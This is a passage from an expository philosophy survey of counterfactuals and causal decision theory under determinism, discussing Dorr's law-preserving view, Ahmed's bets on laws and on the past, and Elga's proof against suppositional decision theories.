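2. Because this stretch of time is finite and includes its endpoints, we can pick out a series of these moments that closes in on a single moment, *y*.
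3. By continuity, the states of the two histories at those moments both approach Φ(*y*, *p*), so the distance between them shrinks to zero.
4. But the distance was always at least ε, which is a contradiction.

Lewis was right that differences grow, but we can make up for this by starting with a smaller difference. If every difference doubled each second, a world that began ε/2ᵗ away from ours would be ε away after *t* seconds. If *t* is the age of the universe, the starting difference is extremely small but still greater than zero.

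The second assumption is that the past is finite. If it is infinite, we can still find a lawful world that stays close to ours over, say, the last ten billion years, but the proof does not establish how close the two worlds are before then.

### From a tiny difference to a different act

The proof does not show that anyone brings Frank a glass of water in any of these worlds. The growth of small differences helps to show that someone does in some of them. In a chaotic system, the laws stretch a small ball of possible states into a long, thin, branching thread that winds through the space of states, so worlds that were nearly alike until noon soon differ widely.

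Variety does not guarantee any particular outcome, so Dorr considers an extreme one, in which all the air in a seminar room rushes into one corner. If the air starts in the corner and spreads evenly through the room, reversing every molecule's velocity will send it back, just as it would uncook Gretta's egg. The states with the air in the corner occupy more than zero volume in the space of possible states. In classical mechanics, neither the motion nor the reversal changes that volume, so the states of evenly spread air that lead to the corner also occupy more than zero volume. The laws therefore allow evenly spread air to rush into the corner. But the argument doesn't show that this could happen after a past like ours, and nearly all the microstates that look like the present one have pasts quite unlike ours.

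To deal with this, Dorr relies on what he calls the Independence Conjecture. Take all the microstates that fit the present macrostate. The conjecture is that, among these, the large-scale past and the large-scale future are approximately independent. If J⁻ is the set of microstates with a certain large-scale past, J⁺ is the set with a certain large-scale future, and P is the proportion of the total volume that a set occupies, then:

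P(J⁻ and J⁺) ≈ P(J⁻) × P(J⁺)

Suppose one in a thousand of the present microstates leads to some outcome. If the conjecture is true, about one in a thousand of those with our large-scale past will lead to it too. So the outcome will happen in some lawful worlds with our large-scale past.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Dorr does not expect a proof soon, even for a simplified model, but there is evidence for it. Chaotic systems often behave like random walks when we ignore their fine detail. Physicists also rely on assumptions of this kind to derive equations for large-scale quantities, such as the Boltzmann equation for gases, and many of these equations are extremely accurate. The law-preserving view also requires much less than independence, since it requires only that some lawful worlds approximately match our past and contain the supposed event.

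If an outcome has almost no probability, the two sides of the formula could be approximately equal even if the outcome never followed a past like ours, because zero is close to any tiny number. The conjecture must therefore be accurate in relative terms to cover the air in the corner. This matters less for ordinary acts, which are not so improbable.

Roulette is closer to an ordinary act. Henri Poincaré analysed it in 1896, and in classical models the winning number depends very sensitively on how the ball and wheel start. Any larger-than-microscopic range of starting states includes some that lead to each number. Dorr therefore expects that the ball could land on any number after a past almost exactly like ours. He expects similar variety in brains because scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as random. If he is right, someone could have thought of bringing Frank some water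 after a past that differed from ours only microscopically.

The laws would even allow freak gusts of wind to carry a man across the world, or to type out *Hamlet* on a keyboard. These examples show how little the approximate past restricts what can happen next, but Dorr does not think ordinary suppositions come true through such freak events. As with the trip to Wimbledon, we should imagine an earlier and more ordinary start.

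### Comets and gold atoms

Some suppositions require more than a microscopic difference in the past. Suppose that everyone in the line of succession to the US presidency was in Washington yesterday afternoon. It seems true that if a big comet had hit the city then, the country would have been left without a president. But no big comet was anywhere near. A comet could, by a freak of physics, eject material and change course, but it could reach only a limited speed this way without breaking up. So for a comet to hit Washington without violating the laws of nature, its path would have to have been very different for weeks or years beforehand. In that case, astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the president could have left.

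Dorr suggests two responses. We could accept that the claim about the president is false, on the grounds that our usual ways of judging counterfactuals are generally reliable but fail in a few odd cases. Or we could keep the laws and the approximate history of the Earth, but not the path of the comet. Unusual arrangements of air molecules could then bend the comet's light away from the telescopes whenever anyone was looking. The laws allow this, but it is an elaborate coincidence to read into an ordinary remark. Lewis's ranking does not clearly do better, because a small miracle yesterday would probably not bring a distant comet to Washington. The comet would have had to change course earlier, which would again give astronomers time to notice it.

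Other counterfactuals depend on microscopic facts about the past. Someone using an electron microscope might say that if they had aimed it slightly further to the left, a particular gold atom would have appeared in the centre of the screen. That may be false if the atom would also have been somewhere else. Dorr proposes that people talking about particular atoms can keep the exact positions of those atoms fixed too, which still leaves countless other particles free to vary.

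Dorr's view holds more of the past fixed than Albert and Loewer's approach, which holds fixed only the present macrostate and the universe's low-entropy beginning. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. On Albert and Loewer's approach, it is likely that if Dorr had raised his arm, Atlantis would never have existed. Dorr avoids this result by holding the whole history approximately fixed until shortly before the act. But his rule builds in a difference between past and future, which Albert and Loewer wanted to avoid.

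### Lavinia's career

If we could construct an equally odd case against the law-preserving view, Frank's case would not favour either side. That case would need someone whose career rests on a claim about the early universe that would have been false if there had been a glass of water on the lectern. No human could formulate such a claim in the language of physics. The claim would have to settle, together with L, what is on a lectern billions of years later, so it would have to give the distances between huge numbers of particles to an enormous number of decimal places.

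Dorr therefore imagines Lavinia, who describes the early universe indirectly. She has devoted her career to the claim that L and the complete truth about the universe's first million years together entail that there is no glass of water on this lectern during this debate. On the law-preserving view, if we had put a glass there, she would have devoted her career to a mistake.

Dorr accepts this and thinks it much less odd than the claim about Frank. Lavinia chose to stake her career on a claim about a particular lectern, so it is not surprising that the truth of the claim depends on what people put there. She could avoid mentioning the lectern by inventing the word "actualistic" for exactly how the first million years went, and claiming that they were actualistic. But if history had been slightly different, she would have used the word for that history instead, and she would still have been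 right.

The two cases differ because the laws are probably simple, while the relevant facts about the past are extremely complicated. People can understand a simple law and spend their lives defending it, but they cannot do this with an exact description of the early universe. Dorr adds that he finds the Frank example persuasive because L is simple, general and informative, whether or not we call it a law. On Lewis's best-system view, those features make something a law, so Lewis's followers have reason to take the example seriously.

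This reply depends on what our universe happens to be like. There may be possible worlds where the laws are enormously complicated and the initial state is simple. In such a world, someone could devote her career to a simple truth about the initial state, and if the laws were kept, a glass of water would threaten her career just as it threatens Frank's on the miracle view. Lewis's view of laws may rule out these worlds, but other views do not. If they are possible, Dorr is willing to say that in them the past would have been the same and the laws would have been broken.

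If the laws and the initial state were both simple, one of the odd results would be unavoidable. Dorr doubts that such a world could contain people, because it is hard to see how anything so complex could develop from a simple state under simple deterministic laws. One apparent exception is a world made up of every possible Newtonian universe with finitely many particles, which has a simple description and contains many people. But the description doesn't settle which person has a glass of water, so this world doesn't provide another case like Frank's.

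Dorr's preference for simple truths also affects his verdict on Leslie's double in the version of the case where the mirror symmetry is not a law. The symmetry of the universe's initial state is still a simple truth, so Dorr is inclined to keep it and say that if Leslie had thrown a stone, the double would have thrown one too. Boris Kment and a referee thought this was false, and that it cast doubt on the intuitions about Frank. Dorr prefers to draw general principles from ordinary cases and apply them to exotic ones. None of this implies that Beth would have cooperated if Anna had, because the twins' agreement is not a simple truth about the early universe.

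### Replies to the argument

Holguín and Teitel agree that Frank's case shows people do not always keep the past fixed, but they deny it shows that people always keep the laws fixed. Suppose Nancy had walked in, announced that she was a witch and pointed a wand at Frank, and he had flown around the room, following the wand. It seems true that he would then have spent his career on a mistake. But the laws allow this event, because freak gusts of wind could have carried him in time with the wand. If we always kept the laws when we could, we would have to attribute his flight to coincidence.

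They find the same pattern in a remark about Hippolyte Fizeau, who measured the speed of light with a spinning cog. Someone might say that if he had got the same results with a slightly faster cog, light would have been slightly faster. We can understand this as a claim about which laws would make the supposed result most plausible. It resembles backtracking, except that we revise the laws instead of the past.

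Dorr can explain the wand example in the same way. When we imagine a man flying around a room, we wonder what laws could explain it, but we don't when we imagine a glass of water. So the example shows that we don't keep the laws in every conversation, but it doesn't change the verdict about the glass. If Frank would still have been right with a glass of water on his lectern, then L would still have been true.

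Nolan uses impossible worlds to try to preserve both Frank's career and the exact past. He represents a world as a set of claims that need not include everything that follows from them. One such set can contain the actual past, the actual laws and the glass on the lectern, although they cannot all be true together. This solution requires giving up Closure. In Frank's case, that means accepting that the past and L would have been the same, and that they entail there is no glass, without concluding that there would have been no glass. Nolan admits that his solution has drawbacks and is not sure that it is the best one.

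Holguín and Teitel also adapt the argument about Frank's lottery tickets to object to the law-preserving view. Lavinia believes that actual history is the best of all possible histories, and she wants most of all for the past to have been exactly as it was. She expects to spend all her money on lottery tickets tomorrow. On the law-preserving view, if she did not buy them, the past would have been different. According to causal decision theory, she should therefore buy them. They think this shows either that we sometimes keep the past fixed when we make choices, or that everyday counterfactuals are only a rough guide to rational choice.

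The simplicity of laws does not answer this objection, because Lavinia can care about the exact past without being able to describe it. One could reply that her preference is bizarre. If she would be almost as happy with a past that differed only in the positions of a few particles, she would have little reason to buy the tickets. But a defender of miracles could say the same about Frank. If he would be almost as happy with a law that failed only once, for a moment, in somebody's brain, the glass of water would hardly matter to him. Frank's preference is still more ordinary, since people argue about whether a law has exceptions. This makes his case better evidence about how we use counterfactuals, but a theory of rational choice should also yield sensible advice for people with unusual preferences like Lavinia's.

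## A bet on the laws: an objection to keeping the past fixed

Frank and Nancy made odd choices because each cared so much about a whole career, but Arif Ahmed's example in *Causal Decision Theory* (2013) requires only that someone wants to speak truly on one occasion. In Dorr's retelling, Alice has good reason to be very confident of L, a deterministic law, and must either affirm it or deny it. She cares only about speaking truly, which is worth 1 to her, while speaking falsely is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L, but Ahmed argues that causal decision theory, on which people should choose the act with the best expected effects, recommends denying it.

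### Why denying scores higher

Suppose Alice uses Gibbard and Harper's formula and accepts the miracle view. Each act's score is then the probability that she would speak truly if she performed it.

If L is true and she affirms it, what she says is true. L and the past together entail that she affirms it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same and L would have had an exception, so her denial would also have been true.

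If L is true and she denies it, she speaks falsely. If she had affirmed it instead, she would still have spoken falsely, because L would then have been false.

Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of L and has no idea which answer she will give:

| Possibility | Credence | If she were to affirm L | If she were to deny L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L holds and she affirms it | 0.45 | She would speak truly | She would speak truly |
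| L holds and she denies it | 0.45 | She would speak falsely | She would speak falsely |
| L fails, and would fail either way | 0.10 | She would speak falsely | She would speak truly |

Affirming scores 0.45 and denying scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so she should deny a law she is 90 per cent sure of. If we keep the law fixed instead, affirming would be right in the top two rows and denying only in the bottom one, so affirming scores 0.90 and denying scores 0.10.

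On the miracle view, the gap between the scores is always her credence that L fails whichever option she chooses. More evidence for L narrows the gap but never reverses it. If her doubt shrank to one in a million, denying would still score higher by one in a million, and the scores would tie only if she were certain of L.

Her expectations about her own answer make no difference either. If she is sure she will affirm L, affirming scores 0.90 and denying scores 1. If she is sure she will deny it, the scores are 0 and 0.10. Frank's and Nancy's best options changed with what they expected to do, but Alice's is always to deny L. As Dorr observes, she can foresee that she will deny L and be disappointed, since she will probably be saying something false. She still thinks that affirming it would be worse.

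Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines how someone might defend this choice to a colleague. Some scientists vote on L by raising an arm to reject it or lowering it to accept it. One of them believes L but raises her arm. When a colleague who has accepted L asks why, she has to answer that L would have been false if she had not raised her arm. She could add that he should be grateful, because his vote would then have been wrong.

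### Two tables for one theory

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that a simpler table, with one column for L being true and one for L being false, gives the right answer. Affirming L wins if L is true and denying it wins if L is false, so Alice should affirm L if she thinks it more likely than not.

This table looks suitable for Lewis's own version of causal decision theory, which divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a complete description of how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does. It looks suitable because nobody thinks Alice can influence a law, and whether L is true seems to settle which answer would be correct. But on the miracle view, if L is true and she affirms it, both answers would have been correct.

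We could stipulate that denying L leads to a false statement whenever L is true. Schwarz notes that Leonard Savage's decision theory allows this because it treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. But if the state includes L and the actual past, it entails that Alice affirms L. We then need to explain why denying L in that state has any outcome, and why that outcome is a false statement.

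### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren's main proposal adopts Nolan's impossible worlds, which he used to keep both Frank's career and the exact past. If L is true and Alice affirms it, the closest world where she denies it has the same past and the same law. That world is impossible, because the past and the law together entail that she affirms L. L is still true there, so her denial is false and the simple table is correct.

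A theory of this kind has to limit how impossible the closest worlds can be. In some impossible worlds, Alice both denies L and affirms it. Such a world matches the actual world in one extra respect, because she actually affirms L. With such a world as the closest, she would still have made a true statement if she had denied L, because she would also have affirmed it. Williamson and Sandgren avoid this by counting worlds with more impossible facts as less close, other things being equal. The closest world then has one impossibility, Alice's departure from what the law and the past entail, and is otherwise as much like a possible world as it can be.

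Some reasons to rank impossible worlds have nothing to do with Alice. Nolan's example is Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. A world where Hobbes secretly succeeded is much more like ours than a world where every claim is true. Denying L, however, is possible, so Williamson and Sandgren also need an impossible world to be closer than every possible world where Alice denies L. They need this because we want to keep both the past and the laws. Like Nolan, they have to give up Closure.

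Schwarz also asks how anyone could assign a value to an outcome containing contradictory claims. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value depends on which of the things the agent cares about happen in that world. This answer is enough for Alice, who cares only about speaking truly. Someone with more complicated interests would need to know much more about the closest impossible world, and Williamson and Sandgren don't defend a ranking precise enough to settle what happens there.

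### Betting on the actual world

Their other proposal uses only possible worlds but changes what Alice is betting on. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing whichever possible world we are describing. If "the actual world" is rigid, it refers to our world even when we describe what happens in another one.

Let L@ be the claim that the actual world, in this rigid sense, obeys L. If Alice had denied L@, there would have been a miracle. But L@ is about our world, which obeys L, so L@ would still have been true and her denial false. Williamson and Sandgren think this is the natural way to understand the bet, because scientists who debate the laws want to know the laws of this world.

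That is reasonable as an account of what scientists debate, but it fits less well with Alice's wish to speak truly. If she had said "the actual world does not obey L" in the world with the miracle, she would have been talking about that world, and she would have been right. Williamson and Sandgren grant that this is strange but think it doesn't matter, because Alice places her bet in our world. Their solution therefore requires her to care whether her answer fits the laws of our world, even when we imagine her giving a different answer in another world.

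We could also stipulate that the bet is on L rather than L@. Williamson and Sandgren reply that, if we use only possible worlds, this is not a genuine decision. They require that how outcomes depend on an agent's acts must not depend on which act she chooses, and on the miracle view a bet on L violates this requirement. Versions of the requirement are common in decision theory, so they did not invent it for Alice. But here it only avoids a wrong answer by giving none, though the right answer seemed obvious.

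Rigid designators also lead to a new problem, which Williamson and Sandgren raise themselves. Suppose Alice can take a bet that costs her $10 if she actually takes it and pays her $100 if she actually doesn't. Taking it is certain to lose her $10. But if she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she will take it, the expected value of taking it is:

0.05 × (−$10) + 0.95 × $100 = $94.50

The $100 comes from supposing that she takes the bet while keeping fixed the fact that she actually doesn't. Keeping L fixed can cause the same problem. Suppose a physicist tells Alice that L entails she won't affirm L. If she affirms it, L must be false, yet affirming it still scores 0.90 on both proposals.

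Williamson and Sandgren therefore add a rule that the agent should ignore any outcome she knows would violate the actual laws. The bet on her own betting is then worth −$10, and affirming L after the physicist's warning scores 0. Both results are right, but getting them requires a rule about which counterfactuals matter to a choice, as well as holding the laws fixed.

### Structural equations

Gallow keeps both the past and the laws by starting from what influences what. A structural equation shows how the value of one variable depends on the values of others. Gallow applies these equations to bets for money, but the method also works for Alice. Let A be 1 if she affirms L and 0 if she denies it. Let M be 1 if there is a miracle, so that L is false, and 0 if there isn't. Let T be 1 if she speaks truly and 0 if she doesn't. Then:

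T := A × (1 − M) + (1 − A) × M

Suppose she actually affirms L and there is no miracle, so that A = 1, M = 0 and T = 1. To find what would have happened if she had denied L, we change A to 0, leave M at 0 because it doesn't depend on A in the model, and recalculate T. The result is T = 0, so she would have spoken falsely. A similar model, with a variable C for the initial conditions of the universe, implies that those conditions would have been the same too.

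Anyone can write down an equation, so Gallow has to say which ones are correct. An equation like Alice's has to meet three conditions:

- The variables must not overlap, as playing poker and playing cards do, and every combination of their values must be possible.
- The equation must continue to hold in worlds not too different from ours where the variables on the right have other values.
- No variable on the right may influence another.

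On the miracle view, A seems to influence M, because no miracle occurs when Alice affirms L and one would have occurred if she had denied it. To avoid this result, Gallow considers more than one world even when a supposition is actually true. In some of the other worlds where Alice affirms L, a small miracle makes her do so in a slightly different way. Since a miracle occurs in only some of the worlds where she affirms L, the value of A doesn't fix the value of M.

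Gallow supports this with a historical example. If Jesus had not been born, the Defenestration of Prague, which grew out of a dispute between Christians, would not have happened. But his birth did not by itself guarantee the Defenestration, because small differences in how he was born could have changed the next sixteen centuries. To avoid implying that it did, we have to consider other ways he could have been born, not just the actual one.

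Gallow's account doesn't imply that if Alice had denied L, the past and the laws would both have been the same, which would be impossible. No correct model contains A, M and C together, because the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle entail that Alice affirms L, so not every combination of values is possible. The account holds the past fixed in one model and the laws fixed in another, but it doesn't settle whether both would have been the same.

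### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One concerns the extra worlds where the supposition is already true. Gallow describes the relevant worlds as those not too different from ours by intuitive standards. But our world is surely more like itself than any world with a miracle is, so the standard must be technical. The example about Jesus supports requiring an equation to hold for different ways an event could happen, but it gives less support for including ways that involve miracles. Schwarz also asks about an act described so precisely that there is only one way to perform it. Gallow replied in the comments that other things in the world could still vary, but Schwarz wanted an independent reason to let them vary.

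Another objection uses a case where the laws are a formula with one unspecified number, either 0 or 1. The actual number is 1. With 1 and the actual initial conditions, a certain past event happens and you don't bet that it never happened. With 0 and the same initial conditions, the event never happens and you make the bet. Schwarz's model has variables for the initial conditions, whether the laws fit the formula with either number, whether you bet, and whether you win. All combinations of values are possible because the formula alone doesn't settle the number.

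In this model, you win if the initial conditions are the actual ones, the laws fit the formula, and you bet. If we hold the conditions and the formula fixed and suppose that you bet, it follows that you would have won. So if you had bet that the event never happened, it would never have happened.

Gallow at first rejected the equation, then accepted that the three conditions allow it and attributed this to a simplification. An earlier paper of Gallow's also required the conditions to hold in the worlds we reach by changing the variables. This blocks the result, but Schwarz finds the requirement strange. A world with a miracle presumably has a different causal structure from ours, so it is unclear why a correct model of our world must also be correct there.

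Gallow says nothing about the past and the laws together, which is a problem for bets on both. Suppose you are confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions are C. You are offered a deal that pays $1 if there are no miracles and costs $1 otherwise, and another with the same stakes on the initial conditions being C. On Gallow's account, you should accept each. Schwarz describes a single deal that pays $2 if both claims are true, $1 if only one is, and nothing if neither is. He thinks this deal is equivalent to the first two, and asks how it can be unclear what to do about it when you should accept both of them. The amounts differ, since the two deals together would pay $2, nothing or −$2, but in both cases you get more for each claim that is true.

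Gallow replied that two bets can each be reasonable when a bet on both claims together is not. Suppose you place a bet by tossing a coin. You can reasonably bet that it won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will land neither heads nor tails. This is correct, but that last bet pays only if both claims are true, while Schwarz's single deal also pays $1 when only one is true. The coin example is therefore not a close parallel.

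Gallow hopes someone will develop models that can include overlapping variables, but Schwarz expects any such model to bring back the original problem. If a model contains variables for the act, the laws and the initial conditions, then supposing a different act must change the laws (the miracle view), change the initial conditions (the law-preserving view) or produce an impossible combination (the approach of Nolan and of Williamson and Sandgren).

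### Laws with exceptions

Kment, Marc Lange and David Braddon-Mitchell all hold that a law can have an exception and still be a law. If they are right, L could still have been a law had Alice denied it, even though a miracle would have occurred. Their view has independent support, because Kment's account of the coin toss already relies on it.

Alice is betting on whether L is true. A bet only on whether L is a law would help her, but a law with an exception is still a false generalisation. Dorr makes this point about his own arguments, and it also applies to Alice. Elga avoids the issue by making the bet about whether certain regularities are "exceptionless" laws of nature. On the miracle view, these regularities would have had an exception if Alice had answered differently, whether or not they would still have been laws.

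### Evidential decision theory or fixed laws

Ahmed concludes that we should reject causal decision theory. *Evidence, decision and causality* (Ahmed 2014) defends evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the act that would be the best news. On this theory, Alice should compare how likely each answer is to be true, given that she gives it. If her 0.10 credence that L fails is split evenly between the two answers, the probability is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90 for affirming and 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 for denying.

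He also has an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren quote a principle that he thinks every causal theory must accept. The principle concerns pairs of possible worlds where you perform different acts but which match in every particular fact that your choice doesn't influence. If one act does at least as well as the other in every such pair, it is rational to choose it.

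In one world Alice affirms L, and in another she denies it after exactly the same past. L cannot be true in both worlds, because L and that past together determine what she does. If L is true where she affirms it, it is false where she denies it, so what she says is true in both worlds. If L is false where she affirms it, what she says there is false, and she cannot do worse by denying it. Denying L therefore always does at least as well as affirming it. Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds block this argument by allowing the same past and the same law to hold whichever answer she gives.

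Dorr rejects the principle behind the argument. Alice's choice influences neither the past nor the laws, but no theory can keep both fixed and still compare different acts in possible worlds. Ahmed's principle keeps only particular facts fixed and lets the laws vary. Dorr sees no need to understand causal decision theory in terms of this principle.

Ahmed argues that any non-evidential theory that gives up this principle would be arbitrary. Dorr disagrees. He keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula but combines it with the law-preserving view, on which affirming L scores 0.90 and denying it 0.10. He argues that this version still has the usual support from Newcomb's problem, because people naturally defend taking both boxes by saying that they would get $1,000 more if they did, and this reasoning uses counterfactuals directly.

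Williamson and Sandgren object that this only moves the problem to the past. Suppose Alice is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence for H, the claim that the universe was once in a certain exact state. If she had answered differently, the past would have been different, so H would have been false. With the same credences as before, denying H scores 0.55 and affirming it scores 0.45.

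Like Lavinia, Alice would have to describe the state indirectly, and Schwarz imagines that God has told her the claim is true. That makes the example far-fetched, but Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and Williamson and Sandgren think that anyone who relies on one cannot dismiss the other for that reason.

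## A bet on the past: why no single supposition rule fits both bets

In 2014 Ahmed published another bet against causal decision theory, this time about the past. Alice is certain of a deterministic law L, and she must either raise her hand or keep it down. Long ago, the world was in some exact state. From some of the states it could have been in, L leads to her raising her hand today, and from all the others it leads to her keeping it down. Let H be the claim that the world was in one of the states that lead to her raising it. The payoffs are:

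| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| Keep it down | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

Ahmed's own version swaps the two acts, but this order matches Elga's later variant.

In either column, Alice does $9 better by keeping her hand down. But she is certain that H is true if and only if she raises it, so she expects either to raise it and win $1 or to keep it down and lose $1. Ahmed concludes that she should raise it. Kment agrees and compares keeping the hand down to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

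Let p be Alice's credence in H. If we hold the past fixed when we suppose each act, the expected values in dollars are:

- Raise: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10
- Keep down: p × 10 − (1 − p) × 1 = 11p − 1

Keeping her hand down is $9 better whatever p is. If we hold L fixed instead, the past varies with the act. H would be true if she raised her hand, so she would win $1, and false if she kept it down, so she would lose $1.

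Holding the past fixed led Alice to deny a law she believed in the bet on the law, and Ahmed thinks it misleads her here too. She could hold the laws fixed in both bets instead, but then she would have to reject the case for keeping her hand down. That case is the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H in place of the million dollars. A causal decision theorist who rejects the argument about H has to explain why it is a good argument about the money.

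### What Alice is betting on

People's intuitions about the bet may depend on its wording. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that Ahmed first describes it as a bet on whether the past causes the agent to perform a certain act. If Alice bets on whether the past causes her to raise her hand, she can make that claim false by keeping her hand down. Causal decision theory then also recommends raising it.

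Another of Ahmed's versions refers to the laws of "the actual world". Schwarz uses a bet to show how this phrase can mislead. The bet is on the claim that everything is as it actually is. If you bet on the claim, you win $1 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. If you bet against it, you win $10 if it is false and lose $1 if it is true. The claim must be true, so you should obviously bet on it. But suppose you do. If you had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems you would have won $10. The mistake is to read the claim one way when judging the bet and another way when judging the counterfactual.

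It also matters how the bookmaker finds out who won. If he just watches Alice's hand, her payoff depends on what she does and not on the past, so she should raise her hand.

We can avoid all this by defining H with a list of the exact past states that make it true. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this version, but he leans towards saying that Alice should keep her hand down. H is in effect a prediction that she will raise it. Learning that someone had made this prediction would be good news for her, but she has no control over whether anyone did. He therefore regards only the bet on the law as a serious challenge to causal decision theory.

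### Elga's pair of bets

Elga gives the past bet the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Alice is no longer certain of L but thinks it more likely than not. H is now the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. She assigns value M to H being true and value T to keeping her hand down, where both values are positive and M is much larger than T.

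| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, raising her hand corresponds to taking one box, and keeping it down corresponds to taking both. Elga calls this case "Newcomb on the past". He pairs it with the bet on the law, where being right is still worth 1 and being wrong 0. Alice now affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. Her credences are the same in both cases.

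Ahmed had already shown that several causal theories give the wrong answer to one of his bets, but that left open whether someone might invent a better one. Elga's result covers a whole family, which he calls suppositional decision theories. To value an act A, a theory of this kind starts with the agent's credences P, supposes A, and arrives at a new set of probabilities, P_A. The value of the act is its expected value according to these new probabilities:

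U(A) = Σ P_A(w) × v(w)

Here w is a possible world and v(w) is how much the agent values it. P_A must obey the ordinary rules of probability and give A a probability of 1. There are no other restrictions on how a theory gets from P to P_A, so the family includes both evidential decision theory and Gibbard and Harper's formula.

The new probabilities depend on the agent's credences and the act, but not on what the agent wants. Since Alice's credences and acts are the same in both of Elga's bets, a suppositional theory has to use the same probabilities in both.

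### The proof

Supposing each act gives a probability to each combination of H and L:

| | H and L | H but not L | L but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros are there because H and L together entail that Alice raises her hand, while L without H entails that she keeps it down. The proof assumes that some theory gives the causal decision theorist's preferred answer to both bets and derives a contradiction:

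1. In the bet on the law, raising her hand is worth a, the probability that L is true if she affirms it. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that L is false if she denies it. If she should affirm L, then d + f < a.
2. In the bet on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth (M + T)d + Te + Tf. Since d + e + f = 1, this comes to Md + T.
3. If she should keep her hand down, then M(a + b) < Md + T. Dividing by M and rearranging gives a + b − d < T/M.
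4. The dominance argument doesn't depend on the size of the bonus T, so step 3 must hold however small T/M is. That is possible only if a + b − d is zero or less, so a ≤ d − b.
5. Steps 1 and 4 together give d + f < d − b, and therefore b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, so they cannot add up to less than zero.

Step 4 matters because a theory can give both answers for some particular payoffs. If the bonus for keeping her hand down is large enough, almost any theory will recommend keeping it down. The result concerns theories that recommend this for every positive bonus, as the dominance argument requires.

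Suppose that Alice is 90 per cent sure of L, has no idea which act she will choose, and thinks H is as likely as not if L is false. A rule that holds the law fixed gives a = 0.90 and b = c = 0.05 in the first row, and e = 0.90 and d = f = 0.05 in the second. A rule that holds the past fixed gives a = 0.45, b = 0.05 and c = 0.50, then d = 0.50, e = 0.45 and f = 0.05. With M at $1,000,000 and T at $1,000, the values are:

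| | Affirm L | Deny L | Raise hand in the past bet | Keep it down in the past bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law held fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Holding the law fixed gives the expected answer about the law but leads one to reject the dominant option. Holding the past fixed does the reverse. Elga proves that no choice of probabilities satisfies both demands.

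### Giving up the dominant option

Evidential decision theorists already reject the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, so they can comfortably say that Alice should raise her hand. Someone who agrees with Dorr or Loewer that the laws would have been the same can also say this and still take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem. Elga suggests they could add, as one might about Lavinia, that giving odd advice to someone with such unusual preferences is only a minor drawback of their view.

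Schwarz has a more general worry about this view. On it, H would be true if Alice raised her hand, but not because she raised it. Nothing good would result from raising her hand, and other things being equal, she would rather not raise it, so it is hard to see why doing so is the better choice. Schwarz still prefers Dorr's version of causal decision theory to evidential decision theory.

Kment also describes a bet that turns Ahmed's example against the law-preserving view. The payoffs are the same as Ahmed's, but Alice bets on whether the state our world was actually in yesterday, combined with whatever laws hold, entails that she raises her hand. On the law-preserving view, a different act would have changed neither the laws nor which state our world was actually in. Her act would therefore have made no difference to whether the claim was true, so on this view she should keep her hand down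 and expect to lose $1. Schwarz's warning about the word "actually" applies here too, because the example depends on it.

### Leaving out what would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to keep the miracle view and give up the dominant option only in special cases. They imagine that Simone can bet on a claim about the past and is 99 per cent sure that the claim is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that the claim and the laws together entail that she won't bet. She may correctly think that if she bet, she would win the car. But she could win only if the laws were different, so betting in the hope of winning is wishful thinking. In their terms, the counterfactual is true but irrelevant to her choice.

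Under their rule, the agent first sets aside any combination of an act and a state that she is certain would violate the actual laws. For each act, she then rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1. Finally, she calculates each act's expected value in the usual causal way. For Simone, the only remaining outcome of betting is a $10 loss, so she should refuse. In Ahmed's bet, Alice sets aside raising her hand when H is false and keeping it down when H is true. This leaves a gain of $1 for raising it and a loss of $1 for keeping it down. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know that any of the four outcomes would violate a law, so she sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

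The rule is less definite when Alice is only very confident of L, as she is in Elga's version. Sandgren and Williamson consider a strict rule, on which she sets an outcome aside only if she is certain that it violates the laws. Under that rule, she would treat the case like Newcomb's problem and keep her hand down. They also consider a rule on which she may set an outcome aside if her credence that it violates the laws is above a threshold, such as 0.99. It is unclear why 0.99 should make such a difference when 0.9899 does not. They do not choose between the two rules.

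Kment tests the rule with a coin tossed yesterday that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. By keeping her hand down, Alice bets that H is true or the coin landed heads. By raising it, she bets that H is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1. Alice is certain of L, so she knows that if she keeps her hand down, H is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she raises her hand, H is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. She should therefore raise it.

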